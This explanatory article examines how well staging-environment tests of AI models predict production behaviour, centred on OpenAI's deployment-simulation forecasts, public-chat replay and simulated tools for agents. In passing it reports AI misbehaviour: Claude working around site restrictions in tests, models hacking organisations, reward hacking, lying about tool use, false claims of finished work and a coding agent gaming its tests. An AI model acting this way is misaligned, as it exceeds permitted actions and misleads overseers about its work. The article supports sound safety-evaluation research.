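# Staging environments as stand-ins for production in AI safety testing: when results transfer and when they do not

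## What a staging environment is and what its results are used to predict

In software engineering, production is the live system, which serves real users and acts on real data and services. A staging environment is a copy of that system without the real users or real effects, where engineers test a new version before releasing it. AI developers similarly test a candidate model, one they are considering for release, in a setting that resembles the one where it will run. They record what the model does, such as whether it misleads a user or deletes a file without being asked. They use the results to predict how the same model will behave after release, when its users are real and its actions have real effects.

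Transfer is the degree to which a result from staging also holds in production. Fidelity is how closely a specific part of the test setup matches the same part of production, and it can vary from part to part. For example, a team can run exactly the software its customers will get but use a script to simulate the customers. Whether a result transfers then depends on where the failure comes from. That setup will expose a bug in the software, but probably not a failure that only a confused or impatient customer would provoke.

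### From test set to release

Staging is one of several steps before a model's full release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, lists the checks its models went through at the time. Offline evaluations scored the model's answers on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and chat. Experts inside the company talked to the model to see whether anything felt wrong. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused mostly on the harm a malicious user could do. For its most advanced models and for risky new products, OpenAI added red teaming, in which people acted as attackers and tried to make the model misbehave. A small number of real users then got the new version in a limited release before the full release.

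Staging comes after red teaming and before the first real users. *Center stage* (2017), engineer Alice Goldfuss's guide to staging environments in Increment, points out that the person who wants to ship the code often writes its tests, and that one or two people cannot imagine every way the parts of a large system will interact. In staging the parts run together, so interactions that nobody anticipated can occur. Staging is more useful for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, than for chatbots that only write text, because an agent's mistakes are actions on files and services, and a list of questions contains no files or services to act on.

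*Dev/prod parity*, part of the Twelve-Factor App guidelines for web applications, gives software engineers a rule for building such a copy: "Keep development, staging, and production as similar as possible." Its example is a programmer who writes code using the lightweight database SQLite but runs it on PostgreSQL in production. Adapters are supposed to hide the differences between the two, but tiny incompatibilities still cause code that passed its tests to fail in production. It recommends using the same type and version of every such service in all environments. Goldfuss extends the rule to security settings, deployment tools and hardware, but with dummy data in place of customers' data.

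Goldfuss makes an exception for user behaviour and traffic, which staging cannot reproduce. This gap is tolerable for a web shop because the checkout code does much the same thing whoever clicks the button. But a language model's behaviour depends on what people type, so staging cannot reproduce a large part of what a safety tester needs to copy.

### The model, the system and the people around it

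The system under test has layers, and each has its own risks. The innermost layer is the model, the trained network that takes in text and produces more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, mentions that researchers got past a model's safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests, for instance in the past tense. A tester can find this weakness with the model alone.

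The model is only one part of a deployed system. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) lists prompts, templates, gateways and human review among the other parts, and notes that the best-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure the offline model rather than the system. In *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, Kota (2026) gives an example of a risk that exists only at the level of the system. Researchers at the security firm PromptArmor showed that text in a public channel of Slack, a workplace chat service, could influence how Slack's AI assistant handled a user's private material, so that private information ended up inside a link. Slack patched the flaw and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. A tester who questioned the model alone could not have found the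 leak, because the test would have included no channels or access permissions.

The outermost layer is the operational layer, which consists of the people and organisations that use the system. Operational-layer risks arise from their use of it and not from the model's output alone. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. If a model drafts a prescription with the wrong dosage, a doctor who checks the draft loses a minute, but a doctor who has stopped checking may harm a patient. The model's output is the same in both cases, so evaluators cannot distinguish them by scoring that output.

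### Why testers often work without live access

Testing in production would give perfect fidelity, but the first reason to avoid it is that a test can do damage. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude submitted real web forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use, after which the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Isolation can also fail. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports on tests that should have had no internet access.

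Privacy is another obstacle. Recordings of real traffic are the most natural test material because nobody has to invent how users behave. But copying them into staging puts customers' data in a second place, possibly in breach of the team's contracts. Increment advises removing everything private, from passwords to IP addresses, which protects users but makes the recordings less realistic.

An unreleased model also has no production record. Developers can look up how its predecessor behaved, but they are testing the new model to decide whether to release it, so no customer has used it yet. Outside evaluators have even less to go on. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have limited access to records of real interactions, which holds back independent study of how AI systems affect their users. An outsider with enough money can build a convincing office full of simulated files and colleagues,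 but without those records can only guess what people in that office would ask for.

### Three claims a staging result can support

How closely staging must match production depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Showing that a failure can happen requires the least similarity. If an agent in staging emails a password file to a stranger, that one case is enough, and much of the environment can be crude as long as the conditions that triggered the failure also exist in production. The tester still has to rule out an accident of the setup, such as a mock mail server that accepts any address when the real one would have blocked outsiders. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence than finding one. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may still be high when a red team finds nothing, because bugs frequently escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

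To claim that a new version is worse than the old one, a tester runs both through the same environment and counts failures. Many defects of the environment don't affect this comparison. If the environment brings out only a tenth of the failures that real use would for both versions, the counts are far too low, but their ratio is right. The comparison depends on the environment distorting both counts to the same degree. Testers can easily assume this without noticing, but it doesn't hold when the two versions fail in different kinds of situations.

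The most demanding claim is a rate, for example that the system will leak private data in 2 of every 10,000 sessions. The tester needs situations in the proportions in which they occur in production, and the system has to fail as often in each situation as it would in production. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay real conversations with an unreleased model in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They judge their forecasts on closely related points: whether they missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether they got the direction of each change right, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones. They call the last the most ambitious.

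### How a test can get the rate wrong

The arithmetic behind a rate is a weighted sum:

production rate = Σ p(s) × f(s)

Here s is a kind of situation, p(s) is the share of real use that belongs to that kind, and f(s) is the fraction of those cases in which the system fails. A staging test computes the same sum with its own shares and failure fractions. The result can be wrong because the mix of situations differs from production, or because the system fails more or less often in staging than it would in production in the same kind of situation.

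A difference in the mix of sessions can make a test understate the production failure rate, even when the model is the same and every test session is fully realistic. In an invented example, a system fails in 1 of 100 long sessions and 1 of 10,000 short ones. Long sessions make up 20% of real use but only 2% of the test, because they are slow and expensive to run. The test failure rate is 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 0.03%. The production rate is 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.0001, or about 0.21%, which is seven times as high.

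Now add a second invented version, which handles long sessions better and short ones worse.

| | Fails in long sessions | Fails in short sessions | Test rate (2% long) | Production rate (20% long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.21% |
| Second version | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.06% | 0.14% |

The second version looks twice as bad as the first in the test, but it fails about a third less often in production. A developer who relied on the test to choose between them would have kept the worse model.

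If the tester knows the true production shares, they can correct the estimate without running another session. The failure fractions from the test are accurate in this example, so multiplying each by its production share and adding the results gives 0.21%. The correction depends on sorting sessions by whatever causes the failure. If the cause were the number of open files rather than session length, correcting for length would help only to the extent that the two are correlated.

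Reweighting test results cannot correct for a kind of situation that the test left out. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica, in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed its tests but had stopped storing data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's code calculated each value when the test requested it. Real users store values that no formula can reconstruct. That situation made up none of the test but might make up nearly all of real use, and the failure fraction in it was close to one.

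The shares also change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on earlier user prompts with models trained on prompts from the same period as the test. As the gap between training and testing grew, the prompts shifted further and the earlier-trained models did worse. This result concerns old training data, so it applies to old test sets only by analogy. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that, across 19 open-source models and 12 benchmarks, recent test results predicted near-future performance better than older ones, which produced larger extreme errors. A test mix that matches production now may need to be rebuilt within months.

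### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Their survey, which covers evidence up to December 2025, gives several reasons. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Even when a benchmark does measure that ability, the score may not predict real behaviour, which depends on who uses the system and how. Systems also have too many possible uses for anyone to design tests in advance for every way they could fail.

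In one of the two studies that Bengio and colleagues cite to support the point about real behaviour, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. It seems safer to conclude that the usual benchmarks lacked the situations in which warmth causes harm, and that a test that included them could have caught the errors before release.

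The other study, which is harder to dismiss, found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. But a high score on a medical benchmark is not a forecast of how many unsafe responses to expect, so the study does not show how far off such a forecast would have been.

Businesses meet the same problem. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release had seen an AI agent or feature pass and then fail customers within the past year. However, all 140 respondents were self-selected readers and panel members, and Kota puts the usual range across VentureBeat's surveys at roughly 42% to 52%.

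## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can draw test situations from its own records instead of guessing which ones occur in production and how often. It collects conversations that users had with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message to make a "conversation prefix", and has the candidate model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran a representative sample of prefixes through a candidate model and counted how often it misbehaved, a method they call deployment simulation.

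### The five steps

Williams and colleagues start by drawing user messages at random from recent traffic, with the same chance for every eligible message. They keep only the conversation up to and including that message, which becomes the prefix. Suppose someone asked ChatGPT for a holiday plan, complained that it was too expensive and later asked about trains. If the complaint is drawn, the prefix contains the request, the old model's plan and the complaint, but not the question about trains. A conversation with 40 user messages is 40 times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one, which is the right weighting for a rate per reply.

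In the second step, the candidate model answers the last message in an environment as close to production as the team can make it. It writes only one reply, because the user's real next message was a response to the old model's reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. However, the old model wrote every earlier reply in the prefix, so a single reply may not show a habit that the candidate model develops over a conversation, such as giving in to the user a little more each time.

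In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has categorised yet. This does not require prompts written to test for a particular failure.

In the fourth step, the team adds any important discovery to its list of categories and freezes a grader for each category. A grader is a prompt for another model, here GPT-5 Thinking, to decide whether the final reply belongs in the category. The team uses the share of flagged replies directly as the forecast, so 12 flags in 100,000 replies gives a forecast of 12 per 100,000. OpenAI can consider these forecasts when deciding whether to release the model.

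In the last step, after release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates. It also repeats the audit, in case production contains an important kind of misbehaviour not on the list.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. A grader that misses half of all lies will miss about half in both the simulation and production, so the forecast will look perfect even though both measured rates are too low. The method therefore forecasts how often graders will flag responses, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. They acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning, which may be harder to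 read in future models.

### Which conversations went in

The data are roughly 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast rates in 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing a tool's output. The team also forecast rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only in retrospect.

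They used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and an automatic process removed identifying information first. They left out Temporary Chats and conversations from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API, which other companies use to build the model into their products. They also dropped every conversation with an attached file because of a technical limitation.

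The same exclusions apply to the forecasts and to the production rates, so they don't make the forecasts look better or worse. But they do mean that the forecasts don't cover some uses, such as a law firm uploading contracts through an Enterprise account or a shop running its customer service on the API.

### How close the forecasts came

To express how far a forecast r₁ lies from the realised rate r₂, Williams and colleagues use the symmetric multiplicative error:

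error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. Ratios suit rare events because being off by 5 per 100,000 matters much more for a behaviour that occurs once per 100,000 replies than for one that occurs 300 times. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so when K of N replies are flagged, the team estimates the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1). No flags in 200,000 replies then counts as 0.25 per 100,000.

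OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger, in its summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and realised rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 category-release pairs.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. In GPT-5.4's production traffic, the graders flagged some categories about 2 times per 100,000 replies and others more than 300 times, so any method that roughly identifies which misbehaviours are common will score well. On the published GPT-5.4 rates alone, the log-scale correlation is about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

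Predicting the direction of change is a harder and more useful test, since a developer about to release a model wants to know what will get worse. OpenAI already had a tool for this called Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. In the system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. A model that does worse on them than its predecessor might still do worse in production, and Williams and colleagues tested whether this happens.

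The comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content across three model changes, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of them, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. When the team included the categories that have no hard prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the large changes.

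Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed on any of those prompts, so each comparison was a tie, which counts as a miss. Without extremism, replay scores 9 of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 of 10, a much smaller lead. But counting ties as misses seems fair, because a test that can't detect a change in either direction is of little use to a developer.

A more serious problem is that the 13 cases were known to be large changes only in hindsight. Before release, a developer sees a predicted shift and has to decide whether to believe it. In Williams and colleagues' rounded rates, the simulated rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. Production moved in the same direction in 10 of those 12, but by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 7. A large predicted shift is a good reason to investigate, but the actual shift will fairly often be smaller.

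### The assumption that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did not beat this forecast overall. The selected rates below are per 100,000 replies and include the simulation's best and worst results.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
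|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

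For the formal comparison Williams and colleagues used a different score, the negative log-likelihood per reply. If p is the forecast and the graders flag K of N production replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The score is lowest when p equals the observed rate, and it rises as the observed count becomes less likely under the forecast. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was slightly worse.

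This score gives common behaviours far more weight than rare ones. The simulation lost overall, but it would have come out ahead without the category for fabricated facts. Without the category for lying about tools, where it did very well, it would have lost by much more. Because the result depends so heavily on these two categories, it is weak evidence for either method.

The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were near GPT-5.2's, and that their pipeline has a fixed bias that hurts accuracy most when rates change little.

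Part of this pattern is built into the comparison. The error from assuming no change equals the size of the change, so the assumption is accurate only when rates change little. Nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. A sensible developer would probably use both the old rate and the simulation, keeping the old rate as the default and treating a simulated change as a reason to depart from it.

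### What the preregistration can and cannot support

Preregistration means filing predictions and the rules for judging them before seeing the outcome, so that researchers cannot later choose rules that favour their predictions. Williams and colleagues filed theirs on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They expected deployment simulation to predict more accurately than both GPT-5.2's rates and the hard prompts, and they expected no new kind of misbehaviour to appear above a set frequency.

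To compare against the hard prompts, they had to convert scores on those prompts into production rates. In each category, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, relating the earlier models' scores to those models' production rates, and used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate. Each line had only three points, one for each earlier model, so the baseline was shaky.

After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same categories, measurement period and statistical tests. They say nobody on the team looked at the production results until 21 April. They therefore call the new forecasts outcome-blinded, but acknowledge that they did not make them entirely before deployment.

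They then looked and found two mistakes in what they had filed. One was a programming error in the hard-prompt estimates, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

| Forecasts | p-value against GPT-5.2's rates | p-value against hard prompts |
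|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections, results seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, the difference between their scores in any category could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The p-value is the share of all possible sign combinations that favour the simulation at least as much as the observed result does. Nine categories have hard prompts, which gives 512 combinations, so a p-value of 0.047 corresponds to 24 of them.

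The final comparison with the hard prompts just reaches significance at the conventional 0.05 threshold. Williams and colleagues don't call it confirmatory, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for that, as both corrections made their own method's results worse. The top row of the table matters more to a developer, though, because it shows the only forecasts that existed on release day. Those forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline.

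### The calculator-hacking miss

GPT-5.1 introduced a new misbehaviour, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model gets reward in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

Williams and colleagues ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found calculator hacking, so the audit would have alerted OpenAI before release. This was the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and it was a fairly common one that the team already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the audit found nothing new in production above the detection threshold of about 3 in 100,000 replies.

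OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would do the same thing in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall to about a sixth of that level, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues concede that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the pipeline in its current form.

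The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, one of the best forecasts in the set. The browser tool is therefore not enough reason to conclude that replay fails whenever tools are involved. After calculator hacking, the largest underestimates, by factors of three to four, were for extremism and emotional reliance, where the harm lies mostly in the words of the reply.

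### Errors from the environment and errors from the prefixes

Once GPT-5.4 had production traffic of its own, Williams and colleagues could measure how much of each error came from the older mix of conversations and how much from the simulated environment. They had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment as well as prefixes from GPT-5.2's. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes, and r(5.4) for the rate in production. Then

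r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket measures the prefix error, because only the prefixes change while the model and the environment stay the same. In the second bracket, the prefixes come from the right deployment, so any difference comes from the environment.

The two parts of the error multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the old prefixes raise it by half, the forecast is 0.75 times the true rate, which is off by a factor of 1.33. A good forecast can therefore contain two larger errors, and fixing just one of them can make the forecast worse.

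For GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If the prefixes account for at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, the environment accounts for at least a factor of 8.

They suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since addressed. This would explain why the environment produced the extreme errors. Users' requests change gradually between models, and most kinds still appear in the older sample, whereas a software mismatch can affect every reply of a certain kind at once. If the browser tool works differently in the simulation, for example, a behaviour that depends on it may almost disappear, however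 realistic the prefixes are. Some of the problem would remain even with identical software, because search results and files change after the original conversation, and a simulation has to reconstruct them or make them up.

OpenAI treats the finding as good news, reasoning that engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. That seems right for releases like these, where each model was a modest step from the one before. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about a release that suddenly gives the model new abilities or tools, since users may then ask for things that no old prefix contains.

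Traffic drifts even when the model stays the same. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between successive deployments. Changes to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain some of this. The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecast dated from 11 December to 31 January, and the production measurement began on 12 March. Williams and colleagues chose a long sampling period for broad coverage, but now think the most recent weeks might have worked better.

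### Forecasts in system cards

In December 2025, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described an earlier version of this method, called "production evaluations", on OpenAI's alignment blog. The 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of the post's categories of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) says only that the earlier research could predict whether a rate would rise very significantly. It also gives estimates for GPT-5.5 based on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations, but describes the pipeline as experimental and its biases as sometimes significant.

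The forecasts became more prominent after the June 2026 study. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, includes forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, based on replayed GPT-5.5 conversations. OpenAI ran both models through the simulation and compared their simulated rates, so that flaws affecting both equally would cancel out. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that false claims of completed work would fall by about 30%. It saw no calculator hacking. The test it used to identify changes flags about one category in ten even when nothing has changed, and OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories.

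OpenAI also tested the environment by using GPT-5.5 again to replay its own production conversations and comparing the results with production. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. This check shows how faithful the environment was for the old model, but not whether the forecasts for the new one came true.

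OpenAI could have used the July card to score its April forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it decided that it had changed the pipeline too much for a fair comparison. The published figures support this. In April, OpenAI estimated that 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet reported no significant difference between the two models in that category. Most of the drop must therefore come from a change in how OpenAI measured. It promised to prioritize scoring earlier forecasts in future cards.

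OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, applies deployment simulation only to coding work by OpenAI employees, and has no section that gives forecasts for ChatGPT traffic or scores the July forecasts. On 54,218 replayed coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes this as a signal about internal risk, because its staff use the model differently from the public. The model safety chapters of two October publications, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), report results on the hard prompts but include no forecasts of disallowed content.

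The closest these cards come to checking a forecast against real use is for internal traffic. In July, OpenAI reported that the simulation had predicted more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5 in coding work, and that monitoring of employees' actual use had shown an increase of similar size, but it gave no figures for the comparison. When Williams and colleagues announced their method on a public forum, they wrote that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses." The fullest scorecard so far is in their own study, which covers models up to GPT-5.4.

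### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators have no private logs to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both work on deployment simulation at OpenAI, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats published. Sheahan and Carroll had recent models rewrite the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with OpenAI's private production rates.

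The old WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44 with WildChat prefixes, compared with 1.75 with recent private ones. An evaluator using WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category would have been right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Individual estimates could be much further off than the average. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of five models, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate.

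GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking when given WildChat prefixes, at a rate similar to that in production, even though the conversations are older than the behaviour. This makes sense because the new model produces the misbehaviour in its reply, and an ordinary question can be enough to trigger it.

The method was much less accurate for behaviour related to agents. Sheahan and Carroll single out six categories, including lying about tools, promising to work in the background and misrepresenting finished work, and report errors about 37 times larger there than in the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so an error 37 times larger would be at least 37. Yet these are six of the eight categories they class as misalignment, and the average error over all eight was only 3.6. They do not explain how they calculated the larger figure.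 A second measure, based on likelihood, also shows significantly worse forecasts for the six categories, so the method probably is less accurate there. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample have at most two user messages, which leaves little room for the long tasks in which agents go wrong.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's written reasoning either, and some misbehaviour is hard to recognise without it. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader who sees only the reply can tell that the model sounded confident, but has to guess whether it had reason to be unsure.

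They also put 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything misaligned in the replies. They then compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding severe misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. Petri's tests use invented scenarios that run over many turns, so they have little in common with everyday chat. Yet the two rankings were almost identical for the 11 models with scores on both, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

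Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the two tests agree, but don't choose between them. Everyday conversations may reveal something general about a model's safety that also governs how it behaves when the stakes are high. An inexpensive test on public chats would then be informative about dangers it doesn't test for. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as making things up or refusing at the wrong moments. In that case the tests agree because both measure general quality, and neither ranking is much use for predicting severe misbehaviour.

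The less exciting explanation seems more likely. About 3% of the WildChat sample consists only of greetings, and it is hard to see how a greeting could measure resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll also found that scores on both tests followed a similar trend over time, and any two measures that improve from one generation of models to the next will rank the models in a similar order. A better test would compare WildChat results with Petri's scores for severe behaviours alone, among models of about the same age.

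The judge is an OpenAI model assessing OpenAI's competitors, and Sheahan and Carroll admit that it may favour models trained on policies like its own. When they repeated the ranking with a different judge, o3, only 5 of 105 pairs changed places. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the check rules out a bias peculiar to one judge but not one that both share. An outside group could settle this fairly easily by using judges from several companies.

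An outsider with public prefixes and paid access to the models can find out roughly which chat failures are common, and has a better than even chance of telling which of two models is worse. Outsiders cannot measure the error in these estimates on their own. The average error of 2.44 is known only because OpenAI compared the estimates with private production data, and it may not carry over to other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues ask other developers to run the same comparison on their own traffic, which would give outsiders an error estimate for each company without exposing users' conversations.

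## Imitating tools, files and online services

A conversation prefix contains nearly everything a chatbot needs to write its next reply, but only a small part of what an agent needs. Suppose a developer asked an agent why a test was failing, and the old model opened one file, changed a line and ran the test again. The log contains the text of that file and the result of that run. If the candidate model opens a different file, the log doesn't contain that file's text. If it changes a different line, the logged result and everything after it no longer apply. An agent's actions change the files, accounts or services that its later actions depend on, and the log records only the results of the old model's actions.

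Even a low error rate adds up over a long session. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls. If a test setup answers 99 of every 100 calls correctly and its mistakes are independent, a session of 200 calls has a 13% chance of having no mistakes.

Testers therefore face a dilemma, according to Williams and colleagues. Rebuilding the exact state of the outside world may be practically impossible, but an unreleased model that acts on live systems could cause the leaks or damage that the test is meant to predict. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) adds that live customer-support tools limit how many requests an agent can make and often have no isolated version for testing. Most testers compromise by imitating some parts of the environment and using the real versions of others.

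### From invented responses to real services

The cheapest option is a tool simulator, a language model that makes up the response a tool would have given. When the agent asks to delete a customer's record, the simulator writes a confirmation but nothing is deleted. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used this approach for safety testing in their 2024 system ToolEmu, and had people check how many of the simulated failures could happen in reality. Such a check can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because the reviewers never see the failures that the simulator should have produced but didn't. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that emulated tools can also be used to trace a violation back to the step that caused it.

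An invented response also has to agree with the earlier ones. If the agent cancels an order, the next lookup should show it as cancelled. SNOWGLOBE, the simulator described in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), keeps responses consistent without a database. It first builds a profile of how the agent's tools relate to each other. It then gives each conversation a partly specified customer and a plan for how that customer's data should change, and the model that answers the tool calls bases its responses on both. The customer-support study used a similar method for 281 tools from a production catalogue, with responses that depended on the scenario.

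Invented responses tend to be least accurate when something goes wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that simulators built from documentation alone returned generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes and formats. This matters for safety because an agent may look for a way around the rule if it reads "only the owner can share this file", but just try again if it reads "request failed". A simulator can also be too lenient, carrying out what a malformed command was apparently meant to do. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents on simulated pages and then runs them in a real browser, where it rejects and records such commands instead of silently repairing them.

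Testers can measure some of these faults before testing any agent. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gives the simulator a known state and an action, then compares the simulator's predicted next state with one computed by a program. Checking one step at a time shows whether the simulator predicts an action's effect correctly, but misses errors that build up over a long session.

Responses recorded from a real service are not made up, but they exist only for requests that somebody has already made. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) criticises saved copies of websites because they severely restrict an agent's freedom to explore. This is a serious limit for a safety test, because the most important action may be one that no earlier model took.

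A working copy can respond to new actions. *ClawsBench* (2026) provides mock versions of Gmail, Slack and three other workplace services, each with a database that the agent's actions change. Its developers compared the mock responses with those from real accounts, which led them to fix 11 recurring classes of bugs and document 65 quirks of the real interfaces. A team that skips this comparison will probably miss many such bugs.

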